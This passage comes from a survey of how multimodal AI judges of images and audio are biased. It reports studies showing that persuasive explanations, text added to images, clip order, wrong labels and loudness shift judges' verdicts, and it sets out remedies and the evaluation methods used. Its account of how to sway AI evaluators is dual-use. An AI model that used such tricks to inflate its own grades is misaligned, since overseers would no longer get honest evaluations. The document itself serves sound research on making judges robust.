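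The criticism doesn't apply directly to black or mismatched images, because any judge that looks at the image would notice them. But GPT-4o's results suggest that calling the judge almost blind is too strong, since GPT-4o makes some use of the image when the text gives it no basis for choosing. The pairs used by Zou and colleagues nearly always differ in the text in a way that gives it such a basis, and GPT-4o tends to rely on that difference instead of the image.

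### Remedies

One easy remedy is to have the judge answer the question first, if it can, and compare the two candidates with its own answer. When Zou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 26.3 to 31.8 per cent on the pairs where detail was misleading, but fell from 85.3 to 80.7 per cent on the others, and overall accuracy dropped by 1.4 points. The judge began treating any detail missing from its own answer as an error. For example, it rejected a good answer that correctly mentioned where a street sign stood, because its own answer didn't include that detail. Giving GPT-4o a written caption of the image didn't help either.

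Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidates:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support. In one example it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that nobody can confirm the model from the picture.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into a single reference.
3. It compares the original answers with that reference and picks the better one.

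The reference now confirms or corrects every detail in the candidates, so the judge can penalise false details without penalising true ones. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The even-mix row uses the earlier arithmetic.

| Measure | Plain prompt | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (%) | 66.45 | 75.78 |
| Accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer (%) | 85.3 | 90.1 |
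| Accuracy where people preferred the less informative answer (%) | 26.3 | 45.3 |
| Informativeness bias (points) | 59.0 | 44.8 |
| Accuracy at an even mix (%) | 55.8 | 67.7 |

This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training, and all eight judges tested improved on both benchmarks. It requires one extra call to the model, which roughly doubled the time per pair for the one model measured. But GPT-4o still chose wrongly on more than half of the pairs where detail was misleading. Sometimes the correction step fails to remove the false detail. When a chart showed 5,200 million likes and one answer said 5.2 million, GPT-4o copied the smaller number into the reference and then used it to reject the correct answer. In other cases the reference was accurate, but the judge still preferred the more detailed wrong answer. Weaker judges improved less, probably because they make more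 mistakes when correcting the candidates.

*MJ1* (2026) proposes a related sequence of steps, on the theory that a model attends less to the image as its written reasoning gets longer. The judge first describes the images, then splits the answers into separate claims and checks them against its description before giving a score.

Training can also reduce this bias. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* takes a correct answer and creates two altered versions, one with a false visual detail and one with both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning. The researchers trained Flex-Judge to rank the correct answer first and the version with both errors last. Its error rate on answers with only a false detail fell from 23.5 to 14.3 per cent, and the rate of errors made despite reading the image correctly fell from 14.1 to 7.6 per cent. The test used the same kind of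 alteration as the training data, so the gain could be smaller on mistakes that models make naturally.

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to check every input. Lee and colleagues tried a plain instruction to verify the question, image and response, and a longer prompt that made the judge examine each in turn before scoring. They averaged the results over all nine changes, and a perfect judge would score 1. GPT-5 mini improved from 0.612 to 0.644 with the plain instruction and 0.645 with the longer prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved from 0.660 to 0.694 with the plain instruction and 0.726 with the longer prompt. LLaVA-Critic-7B fell from 0.647 to 0.600 with the plain instruction and rose only slightly, to 0.653, with the longer prompt.

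The longer prompt had a larger effect on the image tests than these averages show. GPT-5 mini's black-image score rose from 0.111 to 0.372 and its wrong-image score from 0.183 to 0.399. But it also became less stable under harmless changes and less likely to penalise a wrong question, with its score on that test falling from 0.995 to 0.852. Even with the longer prompt, GPT-5 mini reacted to a black image far less than Gemini 3 Pro did with the ordinary prompt, so a developer who can choose between judges would gain more by switching models than by rewriting the prompt.

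## Experiments that add an explanation or alter the picture

A judge normally has the image, so a test that removes it creates an unusual situation. Two other kinds of experiment leave the judge with everything it needs. In the first, researchers add an explanation of the answer and keep the image, question and answer the same. The explanation makes most judges more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the second, researchers make a superficial change to a generated image and keep the request the same. These changes often raise the image's score, though some of the reported increases are too small to be convincing.

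### Adding an explanation to a fixed answer

Models often return an answer together with their reasoning, and a judge then reads both. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested how the reasoning affects the verdict. The researchers chose 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges then saw the image, question, and answer, without an answer key, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two lower verdicts counted as rejections.

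The judges saw each answer alone and with different explanations, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. One was a plain justification, and another was the chain of thought, the reasoning the model produced along with its answer. The rest were persuasive versions using 41 techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsement and threats. In the earlier example of three oranges, a plain justification for the wrong answer "four" might mention two oranges beside the jug and two in front of it. The answer itself never changed, unlike in tests of informativeness bias.

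The table gives the percentage of answers that a selection of the judges rejected. The last row is the average over all fourteen.

| Judge | Wrong, no explanation | Wrong, plain | Wrong, chain of thought | Wrong, persuasive | Right, no explanation | Right, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
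| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Average | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

On average, adding a plain justification to wrong answers lowered the rate at which judges rejected them by 12.7 points, and adding a persuasive explanation lowered it by 12.5. Even after calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted it 36 to 39 per cent of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10 per cent when it came with generic filler.

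Three models rated how much persuasive language the explanations contained. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections, so a filter that removed manipulative language would do little to solve the problem.

The explanation did have to support the answer. Generic filler made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. An explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to do so, raising the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3 to 54.0 per cent. As in MM-JudgeBias, the judges caught a mismatch between two texts more reliably than a mismatch between text and picture.

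### Readier to accept, or worse at telling right from wrong

A judge that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become more likely to accept any answer, or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two changes.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it is. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The judge accepts every answer whose impression is above a threshold. Discriminability ($d'$) is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. The criterion ($c$) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If the judge rejects a share $R_w$ of wrong answers and a share $R_r$ of right ones, then

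$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big]$$

$z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.69)$ is about 0.5 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. A criterion below 0 means the judge leans towards accepting. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

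Suppose a judge assesses 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 | 138 |
| Readier to accept | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 134 |
| Worse at telling right from wrong | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 120 |

The more lenient judge accepts 19 more wrong answers than the original but also 15 more right ones, so its accuracy hardly changes. The judge with lower discriminability accepts more wrong answers and rejects more right ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that changing the payoffs in human experiments also shifts people's criterion without changing what they can perceive.

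In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, the explanations mainly shifted the judges' criterion. It fell by an average of 0.39 with plain justifications and with persuasion, and by 0.45 with chains of thought. It moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Average discriminability rose by less than 0.1, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so measuring only accuracy would have hidden most of the effect.

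The evidence that discriminability stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the criterion moved. For plain justifications, the 95 per cent interval for the change in discriminability runs from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.26. The published rejection rates imply that discriminability averaged only about 0.6 without explanations, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

A lower criterion does the most harm in score evaluation, such as when a developer keeps every answer that a judge accepts. In pair comparison, two answers with equally plausible explanations should benefit about equally, so the judge might still rank them correctly. If only one answer has an explanation, it probably gains an unfair advantage. The experiment did not include pairs, so these consequences are inferences from the criterion shift.

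#### Judges that know the answer

These questions were hard for the judges, and a judge that can't work out the answer might reasonably give some weight to a coherent explanation. The researchers therefore added 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2 per cent of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 83.7 per cent of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 77 per cent with a persuasive one. The drop was roughly half as large as on the main questions, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

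Visual evidence can make an explanation more misleading. In a separate test with everyday scenes, twelve judges rejected 73.0 per cent of wrong answers given without explanations and 57.5 per cent of those given with plain justifications. This fell to 50.3 per cent when the researchers also drew a box around the object named in the wrong answer. The box located the object but gave no evidence that the answer was right.

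The commercial judges ran with the least built-in reasoning their settings allowed, so explanations might affect them less with more reasoning. Asking six open models to reason before giving a verdict only slightly reduced the effect of plain justifications.

#### Instructions that make a judge stricter

The researchers also tried adding warnings and other instructions to the prompt. The most effective one told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers. Across ten judges that saw persuasive explanations, it raised the share of wrong answers rejected from 24.4 to 30.4 per cent, still well below the 40.2 per cent rejected without explanations. It also raised the share of right answers rejected, from 11.3 to 14.3 per cent. By the formulas above, these averages give a discriminability of 0.52 without the instruction and 0.55 with it, so the instruction mostly moved the criterion part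 of the way back to its value without explanations. Telling the judge to work out its own answer first helped less, raising the rejection of wrong answers to 27.5 per cent. If only the answer needs grading, a developer can avoid the problem by removing the explanation before the judge sees it.

Explanations can make a judge stricter rather than more lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models audited restaurant recommendations using written reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly made. When the reviews carried no restaurant names, the auditors wrongly rejected 39 per cent of correct recommendations that had no such account and 60 per cent of those that had a detailed one. They caught nearly all the errors either way. The prompt said that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and in about 60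 per cent of the wrongful rejections the auditors cited being unable to tell which restaurant a review described. A detailed account may have given them more claims that they could not confirm. Whether an explanation makes a judge stricter or more lenient therefore seems to depend on the instructions and on how easily the judge can check what it reads.

### Superficial changes to generated images

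In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed the pictures but not the text. They used 500 images that DALL-E 3 had generated in five categories, such as animals and indoor scenes. Some matched the request closely and others did not. Eight judges each saw the request and one image at a time, and gave a score from 0 to 5 for quality, coherence and relevance. The researchers then adjusted the brightness or tone, added a border, applied a cosmetic filter to faces, drew boxes around objects, or put text on the image.

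The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, one of the two categories where the effects were strongest.

| Judge | Unaltered | Border | Boxes around objects | Text repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 2.05 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 2.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 4.73 |

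Text that repeated the request raised every judge's average score in every category. Boxes had a large effect on GPT-4o but lowered some other judges' scores. The cosmetic filter raised scores from four judges and lowered them from the other four, by at most 0.15 points, so this result is poor evidence of a general preference for attractive faces.

The smaller increases are also doubtful because of how the researchers selected them. For brightness, they tried 16 settings with each judge and category and reported the one with the largest effect. If brightness made no difference and the 16 results varied independently by chance, the highest would be nearly 1.8 standard deviations above zero on average. GPT-4.1's rise of 0.05 points for indoor scenes is therefore weak evidence of an effect. Selection is unlikely to explain the largest increases from added text. The researchers did not choose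 the boxes this way.

Some of the increases may not have made the score less accurate. People rated the unaltered indoor scenes 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, which corresponds to about 1.9 on the judges' scale. The boxes raised GPT-4o's average from 1.14 to 2.05, closer to the human figure, perhaps by helping it find objects it had missed. "Inflated" may therefore be the wrong word for this increase, though it still shows that GPT-4o's score depended on something other than image quality.

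Hwang and colleagues tested whether pair comparison or prompting would remove the bias in GPT-4.1-mini, and neither did. They generated two sets of images from the same prompts and had the judge compare them in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won no more often than the second. After they added text to the images in the first set, it won more often in all four.

Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes had almost no effect. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the score increase caused by borders from 10.4 to 7.4 per cent, mainly because it also raised the scores of unaltered images. In points, the increase was 0.14 with the standard prompt and 0.13 with reasoning.

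#### Checking that a change is harmless

A judge's score should stay the same only if the change to the image doesn't affect its quality, and Hwang and colleagues did not check whether their changes did. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) used models and human annotators to make this check for edited images. They tested five judges on 1,196 edits and compared each shift in score with how much the judge's ratings varied when nothing relevant had changed.

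Stronger colours never changed ratings clearly more than rating the same image again did. A sticker covering at most 4 per cent of the image changed ratings more than brightness, borders or added text did. It moved GPT-5.5's rating for preserving detail by about 2 points out of 10 on average, compared with roughly 0.9 when the model rated the same image again. It is debatable whether this is bias. The sticker left the requested edit intact, but nobody had asked for it, so a lower rating for preserving detail might be fair.

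In pair comparison, stickers and added text tended to lower an image's chance of winning. A false statement that most evaluators preferred an image raised both its ratings and its chance of winning with all five judges. Qwen3.5 also had a strong position bias. Swapping the order of two edits reversed 60.9 per cent of its verdicts, while repeating the comparison unchanged reversed only 10.5 per cent.

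### Whether people would resist better

People are also swayed by good explanations and attractive pictures, so these errors do not show that a model is a worse judge than a person. Neither main study tested people under the same conditions. In the explanation study, four annotators checked the questions and rated how readable and coherent the explanations were, but they did not judge the answers with and without the explanations. Hwang and colleagues collected human scores only for the unaltered images.

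The closest comparison is a text-only study. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people and 17 language models rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 to 5. A supporting argument written by GPT-4o raised people's ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point and the models' average ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

For right answers, the same kind of argument lowered people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points and raised the models' by about the same amount. The models therefore rated both right and wrong answers higher, as most of the multimodal judges did. But the gap between people's average ratings for right and wrong answers narrowed by 0.7 to 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the models, so people did not become better at telling them apart.

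The models in that experiment are now old, and the questions had no image to check an argument against. People might do much better when a glance at a photograph is enough to refute an explanation, but no better on a medical scan they can't interpret. Until someone runs the same test on people, developers should not assume that human labels are free of this bias when annotators read an explanation with each answer.

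## Audits of judges that listen to audio

A judge of speech has to assess the words as well as tone, emotion, pace, the stress on particular words, the speaker's identity, and recording faults such as noise or distortion. Two recordings of the same sentence can deserve opposite verdicts. For example, a cheerful "I'm sorry to hear that" is a poor reply to a caller with bad news, although its transcript looks fine. Pu and colleagues found that judges matched human scores less often for audio than for text, and audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest some reasons. The best judges do use the voice, but the order of the clips, the wording or a label in the prompt often influences the verdict more.

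### How a judge can look competent without listening

Developers usually build audio models by adapting a text model to accept sound. Such a model can recover the words and answer as if it were reading a transcript. The words are often enough, even for judging a speaker's emotion, because angry people, for example, tend to say angry things.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked models to name the emotion in short clips. When the words and the voice expressed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 38.8 per cent of transcripts and 37.6 per cent of recordings, so hearing the voice did not improve its accuracy. When the words were neutral, it was right on 34.9 per cent of recordings, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing, so it made some use of tone. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, it was right only 15.7 per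 cent of the time.

*VocalGrad* (2026) found that the internal activity of some models carried information about volume, background noise and roughness that their answers did not use, so a failure to detect sounds does not explain every error. Some models also defaulted to a single answer. On questions about echo, Gemini 3 Flash answered "increase" for 2.1 per cent of samples and MiMo-Audio for 90.9 per cent. Voice assistants have a similar weakness. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), only 11 of 23 systems changed their actions in response to the audio more than a pipeline that used only the words did.

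Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Audio Judge* that a judge may have little need for the sound. They turned about 7,800 pairs of written chatbot answers into synthetic speech and told judges to consider only the content. The table gives results for GPT-4o-Audio, the version of GPT-4o that accepts sound. Chance is 33 per cent on single pairs.

| Input to the judge | Accuracy on single pairs (%) | Correlation with the human ranking of models |
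|---|---|---|
| Original text | 57.3 | 0.976 |
| Speech | 55.6 | 0.973 |
| Automatic transcript of the speech | 53.0 | 0.974 |

Relying on the words is appropriate here because only the content counted. But the result means that a system-level correlation above 0.9 is not evidence that a judge listens to the voice. GPT-4o-Audio also kept 73 to 93 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers added strong noise, as expected if it could still make out the words.

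Manakul and colleagues also built a test in which delivery matters. It has 82 spoken instructions, such as to tell a bedtime story in a whisper, and 508 human judgements of 13 voice systems. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking reached 0.91 when the researchers prompted it separately to judge the words, the delivery and the sound quality, then took a majority vote.

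Most of that 0.91 correlation comes from systems that differ greatly. The five systems that people ranked third to seventh had human win rates between 56 and 67 per cent. The judge gave all five win rates between 38 and 43 per cent against a fixed opponent. Of the five, it ranked people's favourite fourth and their least favourite first. The correlation within this group is −0.3, so the judge could tell good systems from bad ones but could not separate similar systems.

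### Order and the way clips are presented

A judge can receive two clips as separate files or as one recording with a pause or tone between them. Manakul and colleagues compared these formats on six tasks of about 200 pairs each, such as deciding which clip has faster speech. GPT-4o-Audio averaged 60.2 per cent with separate clips and 65.4 per cent with joined ones, while two human annotators averaged 76.2 per cent. The best of 16 settings also joined four labelled examples into one recording and reached 66.9 per cent. Picking the best of 16 results tends to exaggerate small gains, so the examples may not have helped.

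In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied the swap test to six judges, two of which they could also test with separate clips. The table gives accuracy in per cent from both studies, with chance at 50. The GPT-4o-Audio rows come from Manakul and colleagues.

| Judge | Task | Separate clips | Joined clips |
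|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | Whether two pronunciations match | 46.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Which clip has faster speech | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Which clip sounds more natural | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-Audio | Which clip is free of noise | 39 | 51 |
| GPT-Audio | Which clip sounds more natural | 49 | 52 |
| GPT-Audio | Which clip has the reference speaker | 50 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Which clip is free of noise | 85 | 98 |
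| Gemini 3 Flash | Which clip sounds more natural | 67 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Which clip has the reference speaker | 50 | 88 |

Joining the clips never lowered accuracy in these rows, but it could increase position bias. GPT-Audio's flip rate on the noise task was 61 per cent with separate clips and 97 per cent with joined ones. Its accuracy did not fall because it was already no better than chance. On the speaker task, joining the clips reduced Gemini 3 Flash's position bias. It chose the same position in every trial with separate clips, but flipped on 17 per cent of the items with joined ones.

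*Audio Judge*, by Manakul and colleagues, tested position bias on separate clips, although Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that joined clips cause the bias. GPT-4o-Audio's bias in those tests depended on the question. When it judged naturalness, it chose the first clip in both orders on 33.5 per cent of pairs and the second on 5.0 per cent. When it judged pace, it chose the second clip in both orders on 49.2 per cent and the first on 1.1 per cent. The bias was much weaker when it compared the content of spoken answers, where it chose the first clip in both orders on 8.9 per cent and the second on 4.3 per cent.

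The bias on naturalness grew as the two clips became closer in quality, but it persisted when the difference was large. In the naturalness test by Park and colleagues, human ratings of the two clips differed by at least one point, yet Gemini 3 Flash, the most consistent of the six judges, still flipped on 42 per cent of the joined pairs. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in every trial of all four tasks, while Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, which has the same base model but different final training, flipped on 27 to 55 per cent. Training a model to reason at length therefore does not necessarily make it a better judge of sound.

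The order of the clips also affects specialised judges. In *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) built 5,175 pairs of clips that test speaking style, pace, emphasis, and the speaker's age and gender. They measured accuracy once with the right clip always first and once with it always second. SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare the naturalness of speech, was on average 29.4 points more accurate when the right clip came second.

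That gap understates the bias because almost half of the benchmark's pairs are ties, which SpeechJudge nearly always got wrong in either order. On pairs with a winner, the gap must have been about 50 or 60 points. SpeechJudge's training did not cover most of these traits, so order may affect it less when it judges naturalness. Jeon and colleagues also found that joining the clips made little difference to accuracy, which is another reason to test the format separately for each judge and task.

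A model that judges text consistently can be inconsistent when it judges audio. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer than 4 per cent of its verdicts on text when the options were presented in the opposite order. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, had the same model compare emotional and neutral recordings of the same sentence. Its preferences in the two orders differed by an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies that its verdict changed on at least two thirds of the pairs. Many of these pairs had no clear winner, so the comparison with text is rough, but the difference is very large.

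### Refusing to call a tie

Jeon and colleagues included ties in which both clips fit the request or neither did. The table shows percentage accuracy on pairs with a winner and on ties. The human figures come from a sample of 50 pairs per trait.

| Trait and kind of pair | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-Audio-7B | GPT-4o Audio | SpeechJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, winner | 86.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 63.4 |
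| Style, tie | 85.3 | 18.0 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Emphasis, winner | 95.3 | 82.3 | 79.3 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Emphasis, tie | 76.0 | 19.3 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Gender, winner | 86.0 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 58.2 |
| Gender, tie | 75.3 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 13.2 | 1.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to human accuracy on style and gender when there was a winner, so it can clearly detect these traits. But it rarely called a tie when two clips were equally good or bad. A developer who uses such a judge to label preference pairs would get a winner for many pairs that should be ties, and the order of the clips may decide which one is picked.

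The benchmark also tests judges on pairs with the same words and pairs with different words. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged style correctly on 83.8 per cent of the same-worded pairs and 36.6 per cent of the others, while people did about equally well on both. Jeon and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the text when they judge style.

Differences in the share of ties could explain much of this drop. SpeechJudge scored 65.6 per cent on the same-worded style pairs despite getting only 1.7 per cent of style ties right, so ties must have been a minority of those pairs and a majority of the differently worded ones. If none of the same-worded pairs were ties, Gemini's accuracy on pairs with a winner would be about 84 per cent with the same words and 74 per cent with different words, a gap of 10 points instead of 47.

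### Same words, different tone

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) synthesised each of 189 sentences in two emotions, such as anger and sadness, so that the wording could not indicate which emotion was meant. They also produced a spoken reply to suit each emotion. The judge heard one version of a sentence and chose between the two replies. A judge that ignored the voice would choose the same reply for both versions and score 50 per cent.

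In an easier test, the judge heard both versions and matched each to a reply. The table shows the judge's percentage accuracy when the prompt told it to attend only to tone.

| Judge | One version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 |

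The test with one version resembles ordinary judging, because a real conversation has no second version in another tone. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55.2 per cent on this test without the instruction about tone.

Hearing both versions makes the task easier for any listener. Under the signal detection assumptions described earlier, a judge that matched replies to versions correctly 91 per cent of the time would be right about 83 per cent of the time when it heard only one version, provided it had no preference between the replies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3 per cent, well below that, probably because it favoured one of the replies regardless of tone. Such a preference can't affect the matching result, because the judge has to use both replies.

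Miller and colleagues also asked each judge separately which emotion it heard and which reply suited that emotion when the prompt named it. Gemini 3 Pro answered both questions correctly but still chose the wrong reply on 19 per cent of items. This resembles the error of the image judges that read a picture correctly but misjudged an answer about it. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

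A harder test used whole conversations in which the caller became frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depended on which. With one version of the conversation, all eleven judges scored between 47 and 55 per cent. Five people scored 88 to 92 per cent on samples of 50, so the cue was audible. People's scores varied much more on the single sentences, from 62 to 100 per cent, and some of the judges' errors there may be due to unclear recordings.

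### Labels supplied with the recording

Some evaluation methods give the judge written information about the sound. In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), a text model judging from a written description of audio cues agreed with people more than audio models or transcript-only judges did. But such a description can include another model's guess at what the judge has to decide.

Park and colleagues tested this risk with their own descriptions of 240 acted clips in eight emotions. Adding measured features such as pitch to the descriptions raised accuracy only from about 13 per cent to at most 19 per cent. When the judge had both the recording and a description that named the wrong emotion, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, from 47 per cent with the recording alone. GPT-Audio fell from 29 per cent to 0. Audio Flamingo 3, the best of the six at recognising emotion from the recordings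 alone, fell from 68 to 38 per cent.

A wrong reference label in the prompt had a similar effect without any description. Depending on where the label appeared, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the wrong emotion for 58 to 85 per cent of clips, and GPT-Audio did so for 45 to 99 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a wrong label when the task was to identify the language.

Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they can't check it against the audio. Their test with descriptions is weak evidence for this because the descriptions included a transcript, and five of the six judges could identify the language from the transcript alone. The reference-label test is more convincing because the judges had only the recording to check against, and five of the six repeated the wrong language no more often than chance. Developers who want a judge to verify a proposed label should therefore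 ask for its own answer before showing it the label, at least for traits such as emotion.

### Length, loudness and liveliness

Manakul and colleagues tested for verbosity bias using pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, where one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. GPT-4o-Audio chose the longer answer in 49.3 per cent of these pairs and the shorter one in 37.9 per cent. All four judges they tested favoured the longer answer, each by a statistically significant margin. Some of the longer answers may have been slightly better, since a tie doesn't mean that two answers are identical.

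GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the models still correlated with the human ranking at above 0.9. Manakul and colleagues explain that ties made up only about 20 per cent of the data and that the bias did not favour particular models. The bias could distort the ranking in a benchmark where one system talks much more than the rest, and it could distort labels on individual pairs in any benchmark.

Huo and colleagues separated length from content. They audited Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models trained to assess speech, and asked them to judge sound quality or naturalness rather than content. Five of the six models can compare pairs. The researchers synthesised 149 Wikipedia sentences and simpler versions with the same meaning, using the same voice for both. They counted a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so an average of 0.5 means no preference.

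The fuller sentence scored 0.71 on average, and 0.70 when the simpler clip was padded with silence to the same length. The simpler sentence played twice scored only 0.46 against the original, and with added silence it scored 0.41. One judge, UniSRM, accounts for most of the penalty for silence; the other four judges gave scores between 0.42 and 0.53.

The judges therefore favor richer wording rather than duration, which resembles informativeness bias in judges of images. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference, from 0.701 to 0.695. Human listeners scored the fuller sentences 0.55, but they heard only 18 pairs, so the size of the gap between judges and people is uncertain.

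Huo and colleagues made a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges favoured the louder clip, with scores from 0.54 to 0.62. Human listeners did too, at 0.61, so the judges were no more susceptible than they were. This preference is still an error when the aim is to compare speech systems, because a developer could win by turning up the volume. Setting all clips to the same loudness before judging removes the problem.

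The evidence on lively delivery is mixed. Happy recordings scored 0.41 against neutral ones with people and averaged 0.53 with the five judges, three of which significantly favoured happy speech. Sad recordings scored 0.22 with people and 0.40 with the judges. The judges scored both emotions higher than people did, but each human figure is based on 15 pairs.

Reading the judges' explanations would not have revealed these preferences. In the loudness test, changing the loudness affected UniSRM's verdicts, but its explanations never used words such as "loud" or "volume" and instead referred to general qualities such as naturalness.

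### Whether stronger models listen better

Gemini models used the voice more than OpenAI's models did in the three 2026 audits that tested both. On the benchmark by Jeon and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 46.4 for GPT-4o Audio and 79.2 for people. Gemini did not lead on every task or against every model. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, recognised emotions better than Gemini 3 Flash and picked the angry clip over the neutral one 95 per cent of the time, but it always chose the same position on the noise and speaker tasks.

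Newer Gemini models detect more in audio, but their verdicts have improved less. In the study by Miller and colleagues, accuracy rose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points when the model was given both versions of a sentence, and by 6 points when it was given only one. Better audio perception can also make a judge more sensitive to irrelevant features of the audio. Of the five judges that Huo and colleagues compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the strongest preference for louder clips. That model dates from February 2026, and the audits don't show how later models behave.

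Audits have found that judges are more accurate when they compare clips in pairs, but also that their biases are easier to see. Manakul and colleagues found pair comparison far more accurate than scoring clips one at a time, at 70.5 against 52.8 per cent on naturalness. Huo and colleagues found that it revealed biases towards loudness and rich wording that were mostly hidden in single scores. Both results make sense if hearing two clips together makes every difference between them more noticeable, including differences that shouldn't affect the judgement.

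### What synthetic and edited speech can show

Most of these experiments use synthetic, acted or edited recordings. Editing gives good evidence of cause, because if a judge prefers the louder copy of a clip, only loudness or chance can explain the preference. But it doesn't show how often real clips differ by 6 decibels, so it can't establish how many verdicts loudness changes in practice.

Emotion may also be easier to hear in synthetic speech than in human speech. Miller and colleagues used synthetic speech because the human actors in their source recordings often failed to convey a clear emotion. When they repeated the test with those human recordings, each judge's pattern of successes and failures was very similar, with correlations above 0.9. A Gemini model produced the spoken replies, which could have favoured Gemini judges. When the researchers replaced the Gemini-written material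 in the longer conversations with material written by a GPT model, the Gemini judges still did best.

Neither check covers spontaneous speech on a poor line, or a speaker whose frustration shows only in a slight change of pace. The emotion clips used by Park and colleagues came from 24 actors and contained only two different sentences. A judge that fails on such clear recordings will probably fail on subtler ones too, but it still needs testing on ordinary conversation if it passes.

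## Cross-scoring studies of whether judges favour their own outputs

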